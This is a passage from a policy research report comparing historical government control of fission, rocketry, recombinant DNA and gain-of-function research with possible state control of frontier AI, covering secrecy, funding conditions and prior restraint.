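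Szilard had been paying for his experiments with private money. He borrowed from friends to rent radium, and he set up a tax-free Association for Scientific Collaboration to impress possible donors. Companies gave him little help. In October the Union Carbide and Carbon Company refused even to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite.

By then Szilard had drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August. It warned President Roosevelt that a single bomb might destroy a whole port, and suggested appointing someone to keep officials informed and help the physicists find private funds. It didn't request a government programme. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October, and Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. The military provided $6,000 in early 1940.

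The committee set up in response to Einstein's letter paid for experiments to find out whether reactors or bombs were possible. Wellerstein disagrees with the common account that this was the start of the Manhattan Project, and he thinks another part of the government would soon have set up something similar without the letter.

### From voluntary censorship to the army

Szilard also wanted the Briggs committee to keep fission research secret. At a meeting in April 1940, only an admiral responded to him, and he suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

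Some physicists had already begun to withhold their research. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a student to delay a thesis. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper about a new element, plutonium, that a reactor could make from ordinary uranium. Turner hadn't realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. The United States used plutonium in the bomb it dropped on Nagasaki.

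In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists that described the first step of Turner's process. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, sat on a committee of the National Research Council, a private scientific body. He then used that position to set up a form of prepublication review, in which researchers submit papers to an official body before publishing. Editors would send fission papers to Breit's committee, which would circulate the sensitive ones to a few trusted people. He promised that authors would eventually get credit, with the original date on their papers.

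Within a few weeks this arrangement covered all American fission research, and Weart emphasises that the government had no part in it. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. France was falling to the German army that month, and physicists who had disliked secrecy in 1939 no longer thought it absurd.

It is harder to show that the secrecy made much difference. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi found that the carbon in graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to work, and his university asked him not to publish the measurement. German physicists concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart therefore suggests that publishing Fermi's measurement might have changed the course of the war.

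Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) weaken this argument in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements and found that the best German graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The four American kinds they examined had between 1.4 and 3.4. American manufacturers could use unusually pure petroleum coke, while Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. So the Germans had good reason to reject the graphite they had. They could still have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite was worth looking for, but a German physicist found the boron within months anyway. Grace also concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project a little, and that this may not have mattered because the project was far behind for other reasons.

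The voluntary system had a larger effect in the United States, where it prepared physicists for government secrecy. Wellerstein describes a gradual change between 1939 and 1943, in which individuals first censored themselves, then journals joined in, then a civilian government agency took over, and finally the army did. The designers expected these arrangements to be temporary. For example, according to a review in *Inference* of Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, the discoverers of plutonium submitted their results to the *Physical Review* but had to wait until after the war to publish the details.

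British research led the United States to build an atomic bomb. In the spring of 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium. Most scientists had assumed it would take tons. In 1941 a British committee concluded that the United States could build a bomb. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, didn't share the British report with his colleagues, and American officials continued to believe that a bomb was probably too difficult. Later that year a British visitor bypassed Briggs and convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, that a bomb was feasible.

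Bush took the work away from Briggs, and in 1942 the army took charge of production. Bush expected the project to cost $400 million, but it cost $2 billion, over 300,000 times the first grant. Only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. The government had spent almost nothing when newspapers were describing ruined cities. Its spending grew once its advisers thought a bomb could be ready during the war.

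The government also tried to end the public discussion of atomic energy. From 1943 the Office of Censorship asked newspapers, which followed a voluntary code, not to mention the subject. Wellerstein told WQXR that a major newspaper broke the rules on atomic stories every couple of weeks. In March 1944 a reporter for the *Cleveland Press* described a guarded "mystery city" at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and named its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had no power to fine the paper. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* that Groves considered having the reporter drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that the man was in his sixties.

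Szilard got the government project he had wanted but lost his influence over it. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making the surrender terms public and giving Japan a chance to accept them, but the petition never reached him.

### The fight over civilian control

The public learned about the project on 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Within a week the army published an official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, which explained much of the physics. The government had controlled the research for years before most voters knew it existed. The remaining question was which part of the government should run the research in peacetime.

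War Department lawyers began drafting a bill before Hiroshima, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October. The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, with both posts open to serving military officers. The commission would have had authority over atomic research even in private laboratories, and people who broke its security rules would have faced long prison sentences.

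May's committee heard only supporters, for a single day, and then planned to approve the bill. Kingdon's theory fits this well, because only the War Department had a finished proposal when the subject suddenly became urgent. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill, partly because they wanted a law quickly.

Many younger scientists in the project were furious. They had spent years under army rules that stopped them from talking to colleagues in the next building, and they didn't want to work that way in peacetime. They formed associations at the main laboratories, joined them in a national federation and went to Washington to explain the physics to legislators and reporters. Their protests won a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified against the bill. Alice Kimball Smith describes the campaign in *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the standard history of the movement.

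The May-Johnson bill stalled, and in December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced an alternative that would create a full-time civilian commission. Truman supported it. In February 1946, Canada revealed that a Soviet spy ring had obtained atomic information, and senators responded by giving the military more say over the commission. Scientists and their allies organised another letter-writing campaign, and the senators settled on a weaker military committee that could object to decisions and appeal to the president. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

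This campaign is good evidence that public attention can change how a government controls research. But the scientists also had powerful allies with other motives. Truman's budget officials, for example, disliked the May-Johnson bill because it would have given the president little control over the commission.

The campaign didn't return the research to private control, and hardly anyone had asked for that. McMahon's bill, like May's, put the government in charge of bomb material. The final Act made the government the owner of all such material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. McMahon originally wanted basic science to circulate freely, but after the spy scandal Congress added the born-secret rule, under which certain atomic information is classified from the moment it exists. Congress didn't let private companies own reactors until 1954, after politicians had become enthusiastic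 about nuclear electricity, and even then the companies needed a licence.

### Germany's rocket craze

In Germany, a popular craze for rockets came before the army's rocket programme, so this case seems at first to be better evidence that public attention leads to government control.

Germans were interested in space travel long before anyone could build a suitable rocket. *Cultivating the cosmos* (Brandau, 2012) traces this interest to popular science and fantasy writing of the late nineteenth century. By the 1900s, cheap novels presented the spaceship as the successor to the airship. This fiction did not lead to a military programme, but it also gave engineers nothing to test.

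In 1923 the physicist Hermann Oberth published a technical book on space rockets. It began as a doctoral thesis, which the University of Heidelberg rejected, and he paid for the printing himself, according to History of Information's *From Oberth's "The Rocket in Interplanetary Space"*. The writer and lecturer Max Valier explained Oberth's ideas to a much larger audience, and in 1928 he and the car manufacturer Fritz von Opel attracted huge publicity with rocket-powered cars. Oberth was the technical adviser on the director Fritz Lang's 1929 film *Frau im Mond* ("Woman in the Moon"), which the National Space Society calls a sensation.

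Enthusiasts had founded the German Society for Space Travel, or VfR, in 1927. The club published a magazine and soon had several hundred members. In 1930 some of them turned a disused ammunition dump in Berlin into a test site. They begged companies for materials, used unemployed craftsmen as workers and charged visitors to watch launches. One member was a student named Wernher von Braun.

The German army's ordnance office, which developed weapons, began to study rockets around the end of 1929, just after the craze for them had peaked. Karl Becker, the officer behind the programme, was an artillery expert who had worked on the gun that shelled Paris from about 75 miles away in 1918. He hoped that rockets could carry more explosive farther and surprise an enemy. The peace treaty of 1919 severely limited Germany's artillery but didn't mention rockets of this kind. But that loophole can't fully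 explain Becker's interest, because the army was also secretly developing weapons the treaty did forbid.

The historian Michael Neufeld studied the craze in *Weimar Culture and Futuristic Technology* (1990) and the army programme in *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995). He argues that the craze helped bring rockets to the army's attention and produced the young engineers the army later hired. John Lienhard, an engineer who summarises Neufeld's article in a radio essay, goes further and claims that the V-2, the rocket Germany fired at London from 1944, did not come from military vision at all. He is right about the original idea, but the club could never have built a V-2, and the army paid for it because officers wanted a weapon.

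Public attention therefore contributed to the takeover without anyone demanding that the government act. The Germans who bought tickets for *Frau im Mond* weren't afraid of rockets. Baumgartner and Jones similarly found that enthusiasm can lead the state to promote a technology. But in Germany the craze reached the army through a few officers, and voters had no part in the decision.

### What the army did to the club

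Army officers visited the Berlin test site in 1932 and agreed to pay for a demonstration. The club's rocket flew badly. The officers also disliked Rudolf Nebel, who ran the site, because he loved publicity and they wanted the weapon to be a surprise. But von Braun, who was then 20, impressed them. Late that year he began work at an army range south of Berlin, and the army supported his doctorate and kept the results secret.

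The Depression had already reduced the club's membership and donations, and its leaders were quarrelling. After Hitler came to power in January 1933, the army could do much more to remove competitors. By 1934 the test site had closed, the club had collapsed and the authorities had restricted what newspapers could print about rockets. The army hired some of the remaining enthusiasts, but not Nebel. By 1937 von Braun was working at Peenemünde, a large secret research centre on the Baltic coast.

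Other countries had rocket clubs too. Science-fiction writers founded the American Interplanetary Society in 1930, and its members launched small rockets without the US Army taking over their work. The British Interplanetary Society, founded in 1933, couldn't legally test rockets because of an 1875 explosives law that had nothing to do with space travel. The Soviet government, which was rearming quickly, merged a group of Moscow enthusiasts with a military laboratory in 1933.

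These cases suggest but don't prove that a state takes over rocketry when its army wants long-range weapons. Popular enthusiasm for space travel could also explain the takeovers, since it was strongest in the Soviet Union and Germany. Dictatorship could too, since the Soviet Union was already a dictatorship and Germany became one. But the German army hired von Braun while Germany was still a republic, so dictatorship explains the suppression of his old colleagues better than it explains the army's original interest in rockets.

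### How similar is AI?

In both cases, the research was cheap at first, and a country at war or preparing for war took it over because it seemed likely to produce a decisive weapon. Shulman and Armstrong, and later Aschenbrenner, expected governments to treat advanced AI the same way.

The best objection to the nuclear comparison is that in 1942 there was almost no private nuclear industry to take over. Szilard couldn't borrow $2,000 worth of graphite, and no company would have spent $2 billion on a bomb that only the government could buy. The government created the industry and kept control of it in 1946. AI developers already have their own money and customers, so a president who tried to nationalize them would face opposition from shareholders, users and probably other governments.

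This objection is stronger against state ownership than against state control. Private companies built and ran most of the Manhattan Project's factories under contract. DuPont, for example, built the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State for its costs and a fee of one dollar. DuPont remained privately owned, but the army decided what the plant made and who could know about it. A government could sign similar contracts with AI developers without buying any shares.

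Secrecy would also be harder today. Millions of people use advanced AI models, and researchers around the world have published many of the methods behind them. In 1939, after only a few months of papers on fission, Bohr warned Szilard that the important facts were already public. But a government could still hide new methods or model weights, as the United States hid the details of its bombs after everyone knew that bombs were possible.

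The rocketry comparison has a different weakness. The VfR was a club with little money, no lawyers and no important customers, and Hitler's government didn't allow it to object in court or in the newspapers. Anthropic could do both in 2026. The VfR's treatment is therefore a poor guide to how an American president could treat a large company. It is a better guide to what could happen to small independent groups, since the army hired the people it found useful and had no reason to let the others continue.

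A state can take over research because it mistakenly believes it has a serious rival. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay comparing the history of nuclear weapons with advanced AI, advises people who fear a race to find out first whether they are in one. Szilard and his friends pushed for an American bomb because they feared a German one, but the German project never came close to producing a weapon. The US government didn't know this when it committed to building a bomb in 1942, and its own secrecy made it harder for outsiders to question whether there was a race. American officials now make a similar argument about China, and few people outside the intelligence agencies can check it.

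## Why did genetic engineering and virus research get rules instead of a takeover?

Genetic engineering frightened many Americans in the 1970s, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous have caused alarm several times since 2011. The US government took over neither field. It mostly attached safety rules to its research grants, so anyone working without federal money didn't have to follow them.

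### A pause that scientists observed

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford made some that contained DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals. The next step was to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack worried that the altered bacteria could infect laboratory workers. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he put the experiment on hold.

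A year later, new methods made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these experiments involved animal tumour viruses or might make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs.

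Katja Grace, who also wrote MIRI's study of Szilard, found in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that every laboratory observed the pause, including those of scientists who disagreed with it. Szilard's plan for secrecy failed in 1939 because one French group refused to join. Berg asked for less, since his colleagues could still publish everything they found and knew the pause would end within months. Many signers of his letter were also leaders of the field, whereas the 1939 plan seemed to come from two refugees.

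The conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 brought together about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if the research hurt someone. Grace reports that this scared the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* that most of the research would resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Scientists would continue to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

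### Guidelines attached to grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines gave each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one. P1 was ordinary good practice, P3 required lower air pressure inside the laboratory so that air would flow in, and P4 added airlocks and showers. At the middle biological level, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

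Researchers had to follow the guidelines to get NIH money. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH at the time, emphasises in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they were not regulations. NIH could stop funding a scientist who broke them, but it couldn't shut down a company's laboratory. This limit mattered little at first because NIH funded the great majority of the research.

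Companies apparently followed the guidelines anyway. Grace attributes this to social pressure and to companies having more money than universities to spend on safety. They also had good reason to fear lawsuits and a stricter law.

### The Cambridge hearings

The scientists at Asilomar hoped to calm the public, but according to Time they alarmed it. Newspapers that had hardly mentioned recombinant DNA printed frightening headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing on the subject two months later.

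The strongest local reaction was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. The city council held a hearing on the day NIH issued its guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations (MIT, *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). He also warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein".

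In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 precautions, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Harvard and MIT complied, and the council later extended it by three months. The council also appointed a review board of residents, who studied the science during the moratorium and concluded that the research should continue under slightly stricter rules than NIH's. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban and made the board's recommendations law (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

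The ordinance made the NIH guidelines compulsory for any institution in the city that used recombinant DNA, whoever funded the work, which NIH had no power to do. When the company Biogen announced plans for a factory in Cambridge in 1980, the council asked the same board to consider rules for manufacturing (McKibben (1980)). Biogen came to Cambridge anyway, and the city became one of the world's main centres for biotechnology.

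Hibbard predicted that public alarm would be enough to produce binding rules. It was enough in Cambridge, where the council passed a law even though nobody had been hurt. But the law was mild, partly because the residents on the board had time to question the scientists before deciding.

### Why Congress passed no law

In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new statute could extend the guidelines to all American research. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978. The best known, Kennedy's, would have meant government control. It would have created a national commission to license laboratories, with inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Six of the commission's eleven members would not have been biologists.

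*Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* (Fields, 1977) reports that many scientists had asked Congress that spring for uniform national rules because they feared each city would write its own. Harvard wanted a federal law that would override local ones. The chairman of a House committee once asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

Kennedy's bill was much stricter than they had in mind. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, helped to organise more than two dozen scientific societies against it. The societies wanted the health department to set the standards and researchers to be well represented on the local safety committees. Halvorson also argued that four years of experiments had shown that inserting DNA either left bacteria as harmless as before or made them weaker.

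This was useful evidence, but it came from people who wanted to continue the experiments, and many of the laboratories had been taking precautions. Independent reasons for optimism appeared around the same time. Experts on infection, who had hardly been consulted on the guidelines, thought it very unlikely that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. Stanley Cohen, a co-inventor of the new methods, reported evidence that similar exchanges of DNA happen in nature. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September 1977, and none of the others became law.

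We can't separate the effect of the lobbying from the effect of the evidence, because the lobbyists used the evidence. Berg also thought that Congress lost interest in restrictions when it saw that the technology could make money. But the scientists had clearly helped themselves earlier by raising the alarm and observing a pause that set back their own work, which made them easier to trust. And because the NIH guidelines already existed, a legislator could vote against Kennedy's bill and still leave some rules in place.

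The threat of a law had also encouraged the scientists to restrain themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds that self-regulation is more likely when the government looks ready to step in, when the field is small, and when journals and respected scientists support it. All of this was true of genetic engineering in 1975.

NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979, exempting many experiments and reducing the precautions for others. By 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. A statute would probably have been harder to relax, since Congress would have had to vote again. Also in 1979, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, tried to regulate private companies without a new law by asking the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency to use their existing powers.

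The dangers that worried Berg turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace points out that we therefore don't know whether the Asilomar precautions would have prevented a disaster. The weakened bacteria, for instance, survived better than their designers expected.

### What the scientists left out

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings, two subjects that worried many people outside the laboratories. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the conference considered only experiments that scientists already wanted to do, and ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. Few experts on public health or the environment attended. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, and the organisers would not publish its dissent at length alongside them. Krimsky suspected they feared that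 a visible split would lead outsiders to take control.

Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, replied that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They are probably right that 150 biologists could not have agreed in four days about altering human embryos. But somebody still has to answer the questions that are too difficult for such a conference. Kennedy objected that the scientists had been making public policy in private, and a conference about laboratory safety gave his voters no say over what the technology would be used for.

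The narrow agenda also limited how long the answers stayed useful. jpmarken, an organiser of a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, observes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the original conference treated containment as the same thing as safety. That doesn't work for genetically modified crops, which farmers plant outdoors on purpose.

### The missing military programme

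Lobbying explains why Congress didn't license the research, but not why the Pentagon never tried to take it over. American officers had much less reason to want genetic engineering than they had to want fission in 1942. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States had signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. Even decades later, Baltimore thought natural germs would make better weapons than engineered ones.

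The Soviet Union signed the same treaty and secretly broke it. In the 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Biopreparat's scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria resist antibiotics. The program gives some support to the view that states take over research when they see it as a source of weapons, but the Soviet government already owned every laboratory in the country. Biopreparat is therefore better evidence about secrecy and military direction than about the seizure of independent research.

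### Bird flu in ferrets

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but the controversy is about experiments that may make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread.

Virus research became a public issue in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it very rarely spread from person to person. Two teams with NIH funding investigated whether it could become able to. They used ferrets because flu spreads among them much as it does among people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread between them through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, in Wisconsin and Tokyo, combined a mutated H5 gene with the 2009 swine flu virus and got a similar result.

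In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but not the details that would let someone repeat the work. Leading flu researchers then agreed to a pause in such experiments that lasted about a year. But in March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It supported Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and the journals published both in full.

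The board had learned that the new viruses were less deadly than early reports suggested, since the ferrets that caught them through the air had not died. Its members also thought health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild birds. Officials had found no practical way to send the details only to people who needed them, and the government had little legal power to censor the papers. The board's critics could reply that a virus that is mild in ferrets may not be mild in people.

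### From a pause to a prohibition

The 2011 controversy led to extra reviews of grant applications, but the government didn't stop any funding until October 2014, when the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. That summer, staff at the Centers for Disease Control had possibly exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and the agency had admitted shipping a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, but these embarrassing accidents had more effect on policy than three years of public argument, although the argument had shown officials what to pause.

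A new framework replaced the pause in December 2017 and let NIH fund such experiments again if a panel in the health department reviewed them first. Critics thought the framework was far too weak. The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). It never saw the work on SARS-like coronaviruses that NIH was helping to pay for at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Critics call that work gain-of-function research, while NIH officials argued that it didn't meet the official definition.

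The Biden administration published a broader policy in 2024, to begin in May 2025. On 5 May 2025, before the policy could have any effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct agent such as the 1918 flu virus. A single review body outside the funding agencies must examine any project that might meet this definition.

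Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for current projects and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the review body, until 17 November to send guidance to universities, and until January 2027 to finish their own instructions. The 2025 suspension continues until the review body and the instructions exist.

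The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has campaigned against such experiments for years, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he says it would prohibit work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also challenges his opponents to name one drug, vaccine or test that came from dangerous gain-of-function research rather than the ordinary kind. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could make it harder to respond to outbreaks (Healthcare Purchasing News, *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*).

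They disagree partly about which research counts as ordinary. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, describes 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The report also quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing supporter of stricter oversight, who thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict because so much depends on how officials interpret it. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for the same reason.

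### How Covid-19 changed the outcome

Nobody has proved where the virus that causes Covid-19 came from. Many virologists think it passed to people from animals at a market in Wuhan, while some American intelligence agencies think a laboratory accident is more likely. The Wuhan institute had studied related viruses and received American money, so the debate shifted from abstract risks to whether NIH had helped cause a pandemic.

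The argument also divided the parties. Many Republicans accused NIH's leaders of hiding what they had funded, and by April 2025 the Trump White House was presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin of Covid-19. Trump's new NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, had become well known for criticizing the government's response to the pandemic.

Several parts of the 2026 policy seem to respond to complaints about Wuhan. It prohibits funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", which include China. It also takes the main review away from the agencies that award the grants, since critics didn't trust NIH to judge its own projects. And it replaces case-by-case approval with a prohibition.

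Public attention doesn't explain the timing well. Americans cared most about the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, but the weak 2017 framework stayed in place during those years. The strictest rules came after most people had stopped thinking about Covid-19. They came because an election had put committed critics in charge of the agencies, which resembles Kingdon's account of how policy changes.

The case also complicates the claim that governments wait for real harm, because the pandemic's connection with research remains unproven. A widely believed accident can apparently have much the same political effect as a confirmed one. If a disaster followed the release of a powerful AI model, politicians might restrict AI research before investigators knew whether the model caused it.

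### Could funding conditions reach AI developers?

Under both the 1976 guidelines and the 2026 policy, scientists must accept the government's rules to get public money. Officials can write such rules quickly and without a vote in Congress. The rules can also affect work that the government doesn't fund. Under the 2026 policy, a university that takes any federal life-science money must check all its life-science research and report privately funded experiments that might be dangerous. A false statement by one professor could put the whole university's funding at risk.

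Funding conditions are weaker than government control as this report defines it, since a scientist who gives up the grant can continue the experiment. The difference may not matter much to a virologist with no other source of money. But a company that has never taken federal money can legally ignore the 2026 policy. The policy only "strongly encourages" such companies to follow it and warns that ignoring it may make grants or contracts harder to get later.

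Binding federal law covers very little of this private research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) identifies one partial exception, a programme that regulates who may possess certain dangerous germs and toxins. Congress greatly strengthened it in 2002, after someone killed five people by sending anthrax through the post. Trump's 2025 order asked for a strategy on privately funded research, but the 2026 policy states that a complete ban would need a new statute. Federal officials reached the same conclusion about recombinant DNA in 1977.

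Frontier AI developers depend on investors and customers, so grant conditions would hardly affect them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that the government gets little influence from its own spending. The Pentagon agreement was tiny compared with the company's value, and losing it did not change Anthropic's position. Hegseth's attempt to frighten away its other customers was a much stronger threat.

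University researchers and small nonprofits that accept federal grants would be far less free to refuse the conditions attached to them. A government that relied on them could therefore end up restricting the people who study AI's dangers while the largest developers carried on as before.

Officials could attach conditions to other things developers need, such as federal land for data centres or licences to export models. They could also copy Califano and stretch the powers of existing agencies, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. But courts can strike down such measures, and a developer that builds on private land and sells only to Americans could avoid many of them.

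Voluntary restraint worked for recombinant DNA even among companies, but the conditions were unusually good. The field was small, the pause lasted only months and hardly anyone was making money from the technology yet. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that competition and commercial pressure would make a similar agreement harder today. Consistent with this, no leading AI developer announced a pause in response to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter.

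The 2026 policy places few limits on AI. Scientists with federal money may still use a computer model to design a dangerous virus, so long as they don't make it and no one from a country of concern is involved. The White House will convene a group of officials to monitor such work, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), but the policy gives the group no power to stop it.

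## Can a government make outside research secret?

When two teams wanted to publish their bird flu experiments in 2011, American officials had little legal power to stop them. The US government can usually classify only information that it owns, produces, controls or pays someone else to produce. A scientist with no clearance and no government contract who thinks of something dangerous can normally publish it. The main exceptions concern nuclear weapons, patent applications and exports.

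### The hydrogen bomb article

Under the born-secret rule that Congress adopted in 1946, someone who works out a nuclear bomb design alone from library books may not share it. In *'Born Classified'*, the media lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out that the government doesn't have to show that anyone leaked the information or that an official ever classified it.

The government used the rule against a magazine in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had figured out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from published sources, interviews and factory tours. To show that the design wasn't really secret, he wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. In February an editor asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the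 government sued.

Judge Robert Warren blocked publication on 9 March and explained his decision later that month in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979). He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement by following the article, since the work takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on designs that don't work. He also reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war that the article might help cause.

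This argument can justify censoring almost anything if the feared harm is large enough. Warren never estimated how likely the article was to cause a war. A judge who thought superhuman AI might kill everyone could use the same argument to block a paper on training methods. AI has no born-secret rule, but a government lawyer could still cite Warren, because he added that the danger would have justified his order without the Atomic Energy Act.

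But Warren's decision is a weak precedent. No higher court ruled on it, because the government dropped the case after a Madison newspaper printed a letter in September from another amateur that contained much of the same information. Morland's article appeared in the November issue, according to EBSCO. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the length of the ban at six months and nineteen days. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and that ruling makes any order against publication hard to defend.

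The case may still have frightened other writers. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* reports that the government mentioned a possible criminal investigation when it dropped the case, and that the magazine's lawyer feared this would make people censor themselves. The Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, had urged Warren to seek a settlement and warned him that the same conflict could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

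### Secrecy orders on patents

A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for another expert to build it, so the US Patent Office screens applications under the Invention Secrecy Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. It sends the sensitive ones to the armed forces and other agencies. If the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). The order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who discloses an invention covered by an order risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

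The inventor can ask officials to lift the order and then appeal to the commerce secretary. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that this isn't easy, because the inventor may not know why officials chose the application. The current list of sensitive subjects is classified. A list from 1971, the most recent that outsiders can read properly, included inflatable boats and solar generators.

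At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, up from 5,915 four years earlier, according to Patent Office figures in Steven Aftergood's table *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Officials imposed 356 new orders that year, almost three times as many as the year before, but none on private inventors. For the following year, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) reports in *Your patent sucks* a total of 6,543 orders in force and 18 new orders on private inventors. Most of the inventions under secrecy orders belong to the government or its contractors, who knew they were doing military work.

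Secrecy orders on private inventors could well be unconstitutional, because they block speech before it happens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2018* calls them "constitutionally suspect" for this reason. But so few private inventors receive these orders that courts have hardly considered the question.

The Act applies only to people who want a patent. AI safety researchers usually give their results away, so officials have no application to review. An inventor who does want a patent can often publish first and apply within a year, and by then a secrecy order would be of little use.

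### Exporting an idea

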